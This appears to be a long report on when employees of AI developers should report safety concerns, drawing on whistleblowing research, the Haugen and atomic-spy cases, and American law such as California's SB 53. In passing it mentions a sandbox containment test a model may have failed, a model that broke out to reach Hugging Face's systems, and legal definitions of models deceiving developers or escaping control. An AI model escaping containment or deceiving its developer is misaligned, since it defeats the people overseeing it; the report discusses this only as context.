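The useful result is how much better a group does by voting than by guessing at one another's reasons, since nobody is going to draw lots to decide whether to blow the whistle. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend a vote where people can hold one. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop certain genetic experiments until they had discussed the risks together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. Employees who want slower AI development can organise openly in much the same way, as backers of the "pacing the frontier" petition did. But an engineer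 with one confidential test result cannot poll the company without revealing what they are considering.

Someone who must decide alone can still demand stronger evidence when more people could act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model where the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1. If only one person could act, they should do so if they estimate the benefit to be above 0. If four people could act, each should act only if their estimate is above 1.

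People do not seem to make such corrections naturally. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people bid for an item whose seller knew its value. When a successful bid suggested that the item's value was low, people bid 3.78 on average, though the theoretically best bid was about 3.00. In another version, where the usual mistake is to bid too little, they bid 0.74 when they should have bid about 1.00. The LessWrong post cites a study of federal auctions in which companies did much better. But companies can learn from repeated auctions, while employees have little chance to learn this way because few blow the whistle more than once.

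The others' silence is also informative only if they knew about the test and would have spoken up if they had thought the omission wrong, but people often stay silent in such cases.

### When everyone waits or one manager refuses

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that employees were less willing to raise a problem with managers when many of their colleagues also knew about it. Each felt that somebody else could do it. The three studies were a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and two experiments, one with 163 students and the other with 440 working adults (Maryland Smith Research, *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good.

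The studies concerned problems that people might raise inside a company. But *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on whistleblowing, also found that people were less inclined to report wrongdoing when others had witnessed it. This effect could be large enough to make a report less likely even when more people know. If ten people know about a danger and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is 89%. If a hundred people know and each therefore has only a 1% chance of reporting it, that figure drops to 63%.

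A single manager can also stop a true warning. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a step, since the most pessimistic member then decides. If a warning must pass through five managers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, it will fail 41% of the time. This counts against any rule that employees may never go around their superiors, because a direct route to the board or a regulator gives the warning another chance.

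*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already suppress too much independent action, so a general principle of deferring to the group would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study would presumably have voted against releasing it.

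They answer that the imaginary vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. For a dangerous AI model, those outsiders could be almost everyone. But the engineer cannot show the public the test result before deciding whether to disclose it. The engineer would have to guess how strangers would vote if they were well informed, and would probably guess that they would agree with the engineer's own view.

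Fear of punishment offsets the unilateralist's curse for employees who speak openly. It has less effect on someone who doesn't expect to be found out, so the curse is probably worse for secret acts.

### How far people can undo a mistake

The unilateralist's curse does more damage when the action can't be undone. A mistaken confidential report takes up officials' time and causes the company some trouble, but the colleagues it accuses may never learn that anyone suspected them. A mistaken newspaper story does more lasting damage, because a correction will not reach everyone who read the accusation.

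Once technical details are published, they cannot be made secret again, even if publishing them was a mistake. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

A delayed project can start again, but secret obstruction can still be hard to reverse because people can only reverse a mistake they know about. If the engineer is wrong about the sandbox test and secretly holds up the release, the company may spend months looking for a technical fault that does not exist. Obstruction also lets one person block something that most of their colleagues support. If hundreds of employees can do this, the outcome depends on the judgement of whoever is most alarmed.

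Staying silent can be irreversible too, for example if the company is about to publish a model's weights. The engineer therefore has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed danger. A confidential report usually does well in this comparison because it does little harm if it is mistaken and leaves the engineer free to warn the public later, whereas a public disclosure can't be undone.

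### Money and conviction

The calculations so far treat errors as random, but employees also have reasons to favour speaking out or staying silent. Money is probably the strongest reason to stay silent. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its employees' stakes were worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. The typical employee had much less, because early staff held a large share of the total. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million.

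Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results, so most of their stake still depended on the share price. For someone with $10 million in shares, a 10% fall after a safety scandal would be a loss of $1 million. That can sway an honest person without their noticing, making them too ready to believe, for example, that a colleague dropped a test because it was faulty.

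Money can also make it easier to speak. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion by June. Someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford a lawyer and a year without work, but newer employees have less to fall back on. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could then lose large future payouts. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October warned that their case might have a chilling effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

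The evidence that equity keeps people quiet comes from research on financial misreporting. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies misreporting their finances were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations if they granted ordinary staff more stock options during that time. Posner (2016) gives the study's figures, which cover 663 companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2011. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options over 1.37% of their shares on average, compared with 2.44% at companies where nobody did.

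The researchers could not observe why anyone kept quiet. Another academic called the evidence "largely circumstantial" in a published discussion of their paper. For instance, fast-growing companies may have granted more stock options and also given their staff less to complain about.

Conviction can also lead people to see wrongdoing that isn't there. Many people who work on AI safety read the same authors, have friends in common and entered the field because they already thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. They may assume that an omitted test is a cover-up before anyone has asked why it was omitted. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

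Belonging to a close group may also make people more willing to act. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* covers four studies. People in more cohesive groups were more willing to report wrongdoing in three of them and less willing in the fourth.

Self-regard can have the same effect. It is flattering to be the one person who saw the danger and had the courage to speak. Once the engineer has told a friend or a reporter, learning that the test was faulty would be embarrassing, especially if the engineer designed it.

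These biases do not cancel out, because they affect different people. Employees with the most to lose will tend to stay silent, so those who speak are likely to be unusually convinced. Coxon gave up his equity, which is good evidence to outsiders that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong.

### Checks before acting

An employee who is considering taking a concern outside the company should first talk to their own independent lawyer, not the company's. The lawyer has no shares at stake and probably isn't one of the employee's friends. Lawyers must generally keep such conversations secret, so the employee can discuss the options without committing to any of them. A lawyer can explain which disclosures the law protects and how little the employee needs to reveal, but usually cannot judge whether a sandbox test was sound.

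To check their judgement, the engineer needs someone who understands the test and is inclined to disagree, ideally a colleague who supported the release and already has access to the results. The engineer should show them every run, including those in which the model stayed put, and ask for the most plausible innocent explanation. If the colleague cannot find one, that is much stronger evidence than a friend's agreement. The colleague might tell the managers, so if the managers are hiding something, the engineer could instead take the question to a regulator with technical staff, or to an outside evaluator whom the company has cleared to see the results.

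Before asking, the engineer should write down what would change their mind, such as a bug report that colleagues filed before they dropped the test. Otherwise the engineer could easily explain away whatever the reviewer says. The engineer should also disclose possible biases to the recipient of any report, including shares, a quarrel with a manager or a part in designing the test. The engineer can also apply De George's requirement of evidence that would convince an impartial observer. If the logs would alarm only people who already fear AI, the engineer should doubt their own reading of them.

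People who act in secret can use few of these checks. A covert informant can consult a lawyer but cannot ask a sceptical colleague without risking exposure. Someone planning obstruction cannot safely ask anybody who might object, so their plan gets the least scrutiny, even though colleagues will struggle to find any mistake in it afterwards.

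## What disclosures and spying have achieved, and what they cost

An employee who has checked the evidence and is right about the danger may still change nothing by speaking out, and may lose a career over it. Researchers have measured some of the benefits and harms of speaking out, mostly among people who exposed financial fraud. Nobody has gathered enough cases from AI companies for a similar study, so applying these results to AI relies mostly on analogy.

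### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* to help governments design an AI whistleblower office. They drew their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details. When they could not establish a detail, they marked it unknown, so many of their results are ranges.

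At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, at least 33% also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, and Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. The 27% figure is weak evidence of what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that might have paid them. Between 20% and 33% were complicit in the wrongdoing, which is fewer than one might expect from Davis's complicity theory, though Davis also counts people as complicit when their honest work contributes to a wrong.

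Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a fraud that has run for a decade, but concerns about an AI model due for release next month would have to be reported sooner.

Organisations retaliated against at least 17 and possibly 20 of the 30 people who spoke out (57–67%). Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, followed by unjust dismissal. Four received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

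Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of people whose disclosures succeeded in drawing attention, so the sample cannot show how often whistleblowing works. This selection could have made the retaliation figure too high, because a sacked whistleblower makes a better news story, or too low, because someone whom an employer silenced completely would never reach a list. Even if the lists were a fair cross-section, a sample of only 30 would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on either side of the retaliation figure. The latest case dates from 2020, and the most common industry was intelligence.

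A successful disclosure did not usually end wrongdoing at the organisation. In at least 53% of the cases, somebody later blew the whistle on the same organisation again. Most of these organisations were very large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, so further trouble was likely whatever happened.

### How much wrongdoing employees expose

To avoid relying on famous whistleblowers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, all of which had led to shareholder lawsuits. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

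The study credited whoever set events in motion. For the energy company Enron, it credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. The study could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists, so the 17% figure may be too low.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners, gives a somewhat higher figure. The association's members submitted 2,402 cases they had investigated. Tips exposed 43% of them, and 55% of tips came from employees, which suggests that employees exposed about 24% of the cases. But these are frauds against the employer, such as false invoices. Someone who reports a thieving colleague is usually helping management, while the engineer with the missing sandbox test may be accusing management, so the shareholder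 cases are a closer comparison.

Both studies cover only discovered frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many stay hidden by looking at the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought those clients extra scrutiny. It concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered in normal times. If employees start 17% of the discoveries and the two samples are comparable, employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. Many more employees must know of a fraud and not report it.

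No one has made a similar estimate for safety problems at AI companies. Outsiders probably depend on employees more for learning about these problems than they do for fraud, because fraud leaves traces in accounts that a new auditor can reread, while a skipped safety test may leave no trace outside the company.

### What retaliation costs

In 2009, Dyck and colleagues credited 27 cases to employees, who concealed their identity in 10 of them. Of the 17 people whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not blow the whistle again.

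Seventeen people are too few to generalise from. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used court records to study a much larger group, employees who had sued companies for defrauding the American government. The *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), from the American ethics organisation ECI, asked 75,495 employees in 42 countries about misconduct of every kind, including minor breaches of company rules.

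| Study | Who reported | Share with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud against the government | 79% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| ECI | Employees who reported any misconduct | 46% |

The rate of retaliation seems to rise with the seriousness of the accusation, which makes sense, since a manager has more reason to punish someone who threatens the company with a lawsuit. But three of these figures come from employees' accounts, and people who are suing their employer have a reason to allege retaliation.

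Dey and colleagues therefore also looked at public records. They compared each whistleblower with someone of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same firm. Up to ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was lower by as much as 8.6%, or about $6,500 a year. They found no meaningful increase in divorces, bankruptcies or trouble with the law. They estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would have missed a pay cut for anyone who did not move. Of 89 people whose careers they could follow on a networking site, 52% found a next job at least as good as the old one, though people who do badly may be less likely to keep their profiles up to date.

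Retaliation is common in these studies, but lasting ruin seems less so. Neither finding transfers easily to frontier developers. A loss of $6,500 a year is far less than the value of the shares that some safety researchers there would forfeit. Beri and Baker add that the industry is close-knit, which could make it harder to escape a reputation for disloyalty.

### Whether rewards bring more reports or worse ones

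Under the American False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues used this law to test whether financial rewards encourage people to report fraud. They found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for how heavily the state regulated each industry and how many layers of management its firms had. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous suits, so rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations.

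Dey and colleagues had a better test because three appeals courts had made such lawsuits more rewarding in their regions at different times. Courts in those regions received 6.9% more lawsuits compared with courts elsewhere. Government lawyers spent 36.5% longer investigating them, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%. These results suggest that the extra suits were not mostly worthless, since worthless suits would probably be dismissed sooner and settled less often.

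The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall when rewards rose, although critics also fear that rewards lead employees to bypass their companies. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (Iwasaki, 2025) likewise rejects the claim that rewards for outside reports considerably discourage internal ones. An earlier version of the Dey study (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) noted that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first. It also noted that only 30% of the suits settled, which raised the worry that many had no merit. But an honest accusation can fail for lack of proof, and a low success rate under a reward scheme does not show what the rate would be without one.

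The money is also distributed unevenly, which the average doesn't show. A whistleblower in the 2021 study could expect about $140,000, enough to cover the estimated loss of income for some 21 years, but most suits paid nothing. The three settled cases in the 2009 study paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

A regulator that offers rewards has to read many useless tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent roughly 12,000. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. These figures don't show what share of the tips were good, because awards often relate to tips from earlier years and the SEC pays only when a case brings penalties of over $1 million. But a small AI office would still need enough staff to find an engineer's report among thousands of others.

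Legal protection, like rewards, can encourage false reports. In the laboratory experiment in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, protecting anyone who believed their claim increased both true and false reports. The false ones made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring facts as a condition of protection reduced the problem. The participants were playing a game, so the experiment doesn't show how large this risk is in a real company.

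Rewards may also encourage delay. Wainberg of Florida Atlantic University warned in *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017) that people may wait for a fraud to grow in order to get a larger reward. The SEC tries to deter this by paying late reporters less, and in 2025 it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay. A few weeks' delay in reporting a dangerous AI model could make the report useless.

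Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower office should pay whistleblowers, perhaps more than the 10–30% of penalties that the SEC offers, because AI staff have more to lose. A 30% reward would replace $10 million in lost shares only if the penalty exceeded $33 million. An employee who warned of a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because the company would owe no penalty.

### Haugen and Facebook

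Frances Haugen's case is the closest large precedent for a disclosure about an AI developer, because she revealed what a technology company's own researchers had found about its products. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. In one internal study, about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Facebook's Instagram app made them feel worse. Facebook replied that reporters had misread the research and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful.

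The Journal began its series in September, and within two weeks Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen testified to the Senate in early October and to British and European legislators soon afterwards. In November, a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people.

Lasting change was slower and is harder to credit to Haugen. More than 40 states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Instagram introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers that September, three years after the first articles. Parents, foreign regulators and other former employees had also been pressing for such changes, and might have won some of them without her.

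The company was able to pause a new product in two weeks because the product had not yet launched, but it took years to change one that people already used. The pressure for that change came largely from officials who could sue or demand records. Haugen had given them documents to work from, whereas Coxon alarmed Congress in three days but gave officials no documents.

### The atomic spies

The scientists who gave American nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s are the best-documented case of covert action by people who thought they were preventing a catastrophe. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, was already spying when Britain sent him to join the Manhattan Project. Ted Hall, an American physicist, took his job there without intending to spy, but offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944, at the age of 19. Hall said that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail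 by the only power with the bomb.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. It was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design had reached Moscow from two separate spies. Having two sources gave Soviet scientists some confidence that the design was genuine, which they badly needed because the project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the test failed.

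Less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce spied for the Soviet Union, and it is uncertain how much time they saved the Soviet bomb programme. The historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists were capable enough to have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that the spies saved them two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, pointed out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously that it may have saved them no time, though it certainly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, but it is more plausible because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

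A gain of two years could have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out. The spies may have helped cause the Korean War. Hall suggested half a century later that they might instead have prevented an American nuclear attack on China. Neither possibility can be ruled out even now, and Hall had far less information at 19. Someone at an AI company who hopes to make the world safer by helping a rival would have the same difficulty predicting the consequences.

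The damage to trust is easier to trace. In early 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. The news probably reduced the chance of placing nuclear weapons under international control. It also strengthened the supporters of strict secrecy in Congress, which that summer barred the United States from sharing weapons research even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Suspicion also fell on innocent people. Fuchs said he confessed partly to spare his friends at a British laboratory from suspicion. In the 1950s the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions, and he went on to build missiles for China.

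Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project less than its defenders hoped. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided information among its staff and hid the work from Congress for fear that it would cut off funding, but spies still infiltrated the project. If an AI developer tightens its rules against leaks, safety staff and legislators could likewise know less while a determined spy still gets in.

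### How far the comparison with AI holds

The atomic spies gave a rival the means to build the weapon, so their history is mainly a warning against passing technical secrets to a competitor or another country. It applies less to an engineer who secretly tells a regulator about a failed test, because that doesn't give a rival the means to build the technology.

Even then, the time saved might differ. If AI progress comes mostly from using more computing power, a stolen idea helps only a rival that has the chips. Much of a leading researcher's skill is also knowing which experiments are worth running, which is hard to write down. Shlegeris observes that freely downloadable models are not far behind closed ones, which suggests that a rival would gain less from algorithms than the Soviet Union did from the bomb design. But someone who copies a finished model's weights has the working product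 and needs only computers to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it received the design.

Leaks between rivals could also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by taking less care. The danger was greatest when the teams were hostile, knew about one another's progress and were nearly level. Spying tends to produce all three conditions. A later model, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, found that a close race can sometimes be safer, because a team that is far behind may skimp on safety to have any chance of winning. Both results are mathematical and depend on the models' assumptions.

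The only direct evidence from AI companies is the complaint by Korbak, Wang and Balesni that the article about Astra damaged their work on an agreement between developers. If they are right, a leak about a safety problem set back a plan to deal with that problem. They had first-hand knowledge of the negotiations, but they were also suspected of the leak, which gave them a reason to stress the harm it did.

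### More secrecy or better conduct?

Opponents of leaks say companies respond by telling their safety staff less, while defenders say managers behave better when they fear exposure. Both effects have happened outside AI.

The strongest evidence that whistleblowing improves conduct comes from healthcare. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied four groups of successful whistleblower lawsuits over fraudulent bills to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. He compared spending on the treatments named in the lawsuits with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. The suits brought $1.9 billion in settlements and reduced spending by about $18.9 billion over the first five years, as providers stopped billing for such treatments. The ratio of savings to settlements varied widely among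 the four groups. He examined patients' health in only one group, and found no sign that the lawsuits had harmed it.

*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) tested whether the possibility of a report is enough to deter fraud. When the SEC began its whistleblower reward programme in 2011, some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws. At the companies that did not, a score that estimates the risk of false accounts fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The score only predicts fraud, so some managers may have become better at hiding it.

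In both studies, employees could take evidence to a government that could impose large penalties for breaking a fairly clear law. Neither study shows that a leak to a newspaper would have the same effect, or that any disclosure would improve conduct that is legal.

Some of the evidence for greater secrecy concerns Facebook (now Meta), Haugen's former employer. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that, to limit leaks, Facebook had closed some internal discussion groups on platform safety to most of its staff. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that current and former employees had told Congress that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business since 2022.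 If the employees are right, Haugen's disclosures made it harder for the company's researchers to find further safety problems.

There is much less evidence from AI companies themselves. OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity within days of the Vox articles, which is good evidence that exposure can change a developer's conduct. But the company could abandon that contract term at little expense, and nobody has shown that a leak made a developer test its models more carefully. The evidence of harm is also limited. Koch's remark that leaks and separation between teams made each other worse at OpenAI was partly hearsay, and the chilling effect that the three dismissed researchers predicted has not been confirmed.

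The analogies favour confidential reports to an authority that can impose penalties. Such a report puts pressure on managers without helping a competitor, and it gives colleagues less reason to fear being quoted in a newspaper. But it can still make a company secretive. If a regulator forced the engineer's managers to publish the sandbox test, they might correct that report and tell the team to discuss later failures only in person. The next engineer would have no log to show, unless the law required the company to keep one.

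## What American law protects and punishes

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for almost any reason or none. Whistleblowing law consists of exceptions to this rule, each covering particular people who report particular matters to particular recipients. If the engineer tells two people about the missing sandbox test on the same day, the law may protect one disclosure but allow the company to dismiss the engineer for the other.

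Judges created one of the exceptions. Richard Green inspected parts for an aircraft supplier and lost his job after telling managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), California's Supreme Court let him sue because federal air safety rules expressed a public policy, and employers may not punish people for upholding such a policy. The engineer's complaint is much like Green's, but until 2026 no comparable rule covered the safety tests of AI models.

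### Telling a manager

California's general whistleblowing law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe someone broke the law, but does not have to be right.

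The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for an evaluation team. It also applies if the recipient already knew about the problem, as California's Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case about a bar worker who had complained to the bar's owner about unpaid wages. So complaining to the manager who hid the test does not disqualify the engineer.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added rules for frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives extra protection to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes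 a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and what it has done. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. In its published policy, OpenAI promises an answer to a safety concern only when the review ends, which on its face falls short of the monthly update requirement.

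The Institute for Law and AI noticed that SB 53 lets anyone who believes in good faith that there is a danger use the anonymous channel, but its ban on retaliation protects only people with reasonable cause for their belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

Even employees with good evidence of danger often struggle to prove why they lost their job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

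California law makes retaliation disputes easier for the employee to win. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A separate law presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, though the company can rebut that presumption.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order, for example to keep their job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay their legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a misleading safety statement, so the employee's lawsuit is a greater threat to a large developer than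 the fine.

### Telling a state regulator

Any employee can report a suspected breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, follow their own safety frameworks and avoid materially misleading statements about either. Before 2026, a company could break a published safety promise without clearly breaking any law, so its employees had no clear violation to report.

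Covered employees may also report lawful company activities if they have reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

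The definition excludes many risks. As the Institute for Law and AI points out, it does not cover a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. It also excludes any cyberattack directed by a person, however large. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had warned officials that a model might break out and reach Hugging Face's systems, as one did in July. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed grounds to expect far more harm than the break-in is known to have caused.

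California's law also leaves unclear which employees it covers. It protects those responsible for addressing the risk of an incident, and a court could decide that this means anyone who works on information security or only a few people on the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, although developers often use them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises this and other late amendments. New York's law does cover contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

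SB 53 is stronger on confidentiality agreements. A developer violates it by entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, whether or not the developer enforces the contract. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, though the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies.

The two California laws treat trade secrets differently. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from disciplining someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, while SB 53 has no such exception. An employee who is unsure whether SB 53 covers them therefore has a strong reason to describe what went wrong without handing over technical files.

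SB 53 requires companies to preserve only some evidence. A company that redacts a published safety document must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require a company to keep the logs of a test it never mentioned.

### Telling the SEC

Federal law gives much stronger protection to employees who report fraud on investors than to those who report dangers to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of the SEC's rules to a federal agency, Congress or a manager. In 2010 Congress extended this protection to employees of listed companies' subsidiaries, so it can cover AI staff at Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is listed. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026.

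In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections also cover employees of a listed company's contractors. The ruling could help an employee of an evaluation firm hired by a listed AI developer if the firm punished them for reporting the developer's fraud. It is less clear that it would help if the developer simply stopped working with them.

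The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's reward programme and entitled SEC whistleblowers to double back pay if their employer retaliates. It also covers employees of unlisted companies, because those companies can defraud investors too. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the employee must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Neither act therefore protects someone at an unlisted developer who tells only a manager.

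SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an unlisted energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman with similar concerns about OpenAI's agreements, according to the senator's office.

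The engineer could use these laws only if the missing test matters to investors. A failed containment test might matter to them if the company was using its safety record to sell shares, or if disclosing the failure would delay an important product. A danger to the public that would not affect the share price is outside the SEC's remit.

### Telling Congress

No general law protects private employees who warn a member of Congress about a dangerous product. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to Congress about fraud at a listed company. New York's law counts Congress as a public body to which employees can report. California's SB 53 allows covered employees to tell "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term, so a court might or might not include a single senator's office. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects testimony before a public body that is holding an inquiry, so testifying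 at a hearing is safer than talking privately with a legislator's staff.

Several AI developers have government contracts, and two federal laws also protect employees of government contractors who report certain wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. Protected reports include those about "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The wording does not plainly require the danger to come from work on the contract, but a court could read it more narrowly, and nobody seems to have tested how it applies to an AI model.

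Congress may soon strengthen protections for whistleblowers at defence contractors. According to congress.wiki (2026), the Senate passed a bill on 21 May to protect them when a federal employee orders retaliation. Newsroom America reported that the bill was on the House's list for 30 November.

### Telling a lawyer

An employee can generally ask their own lawyer for advice in confidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. A company that does not mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee under the act.

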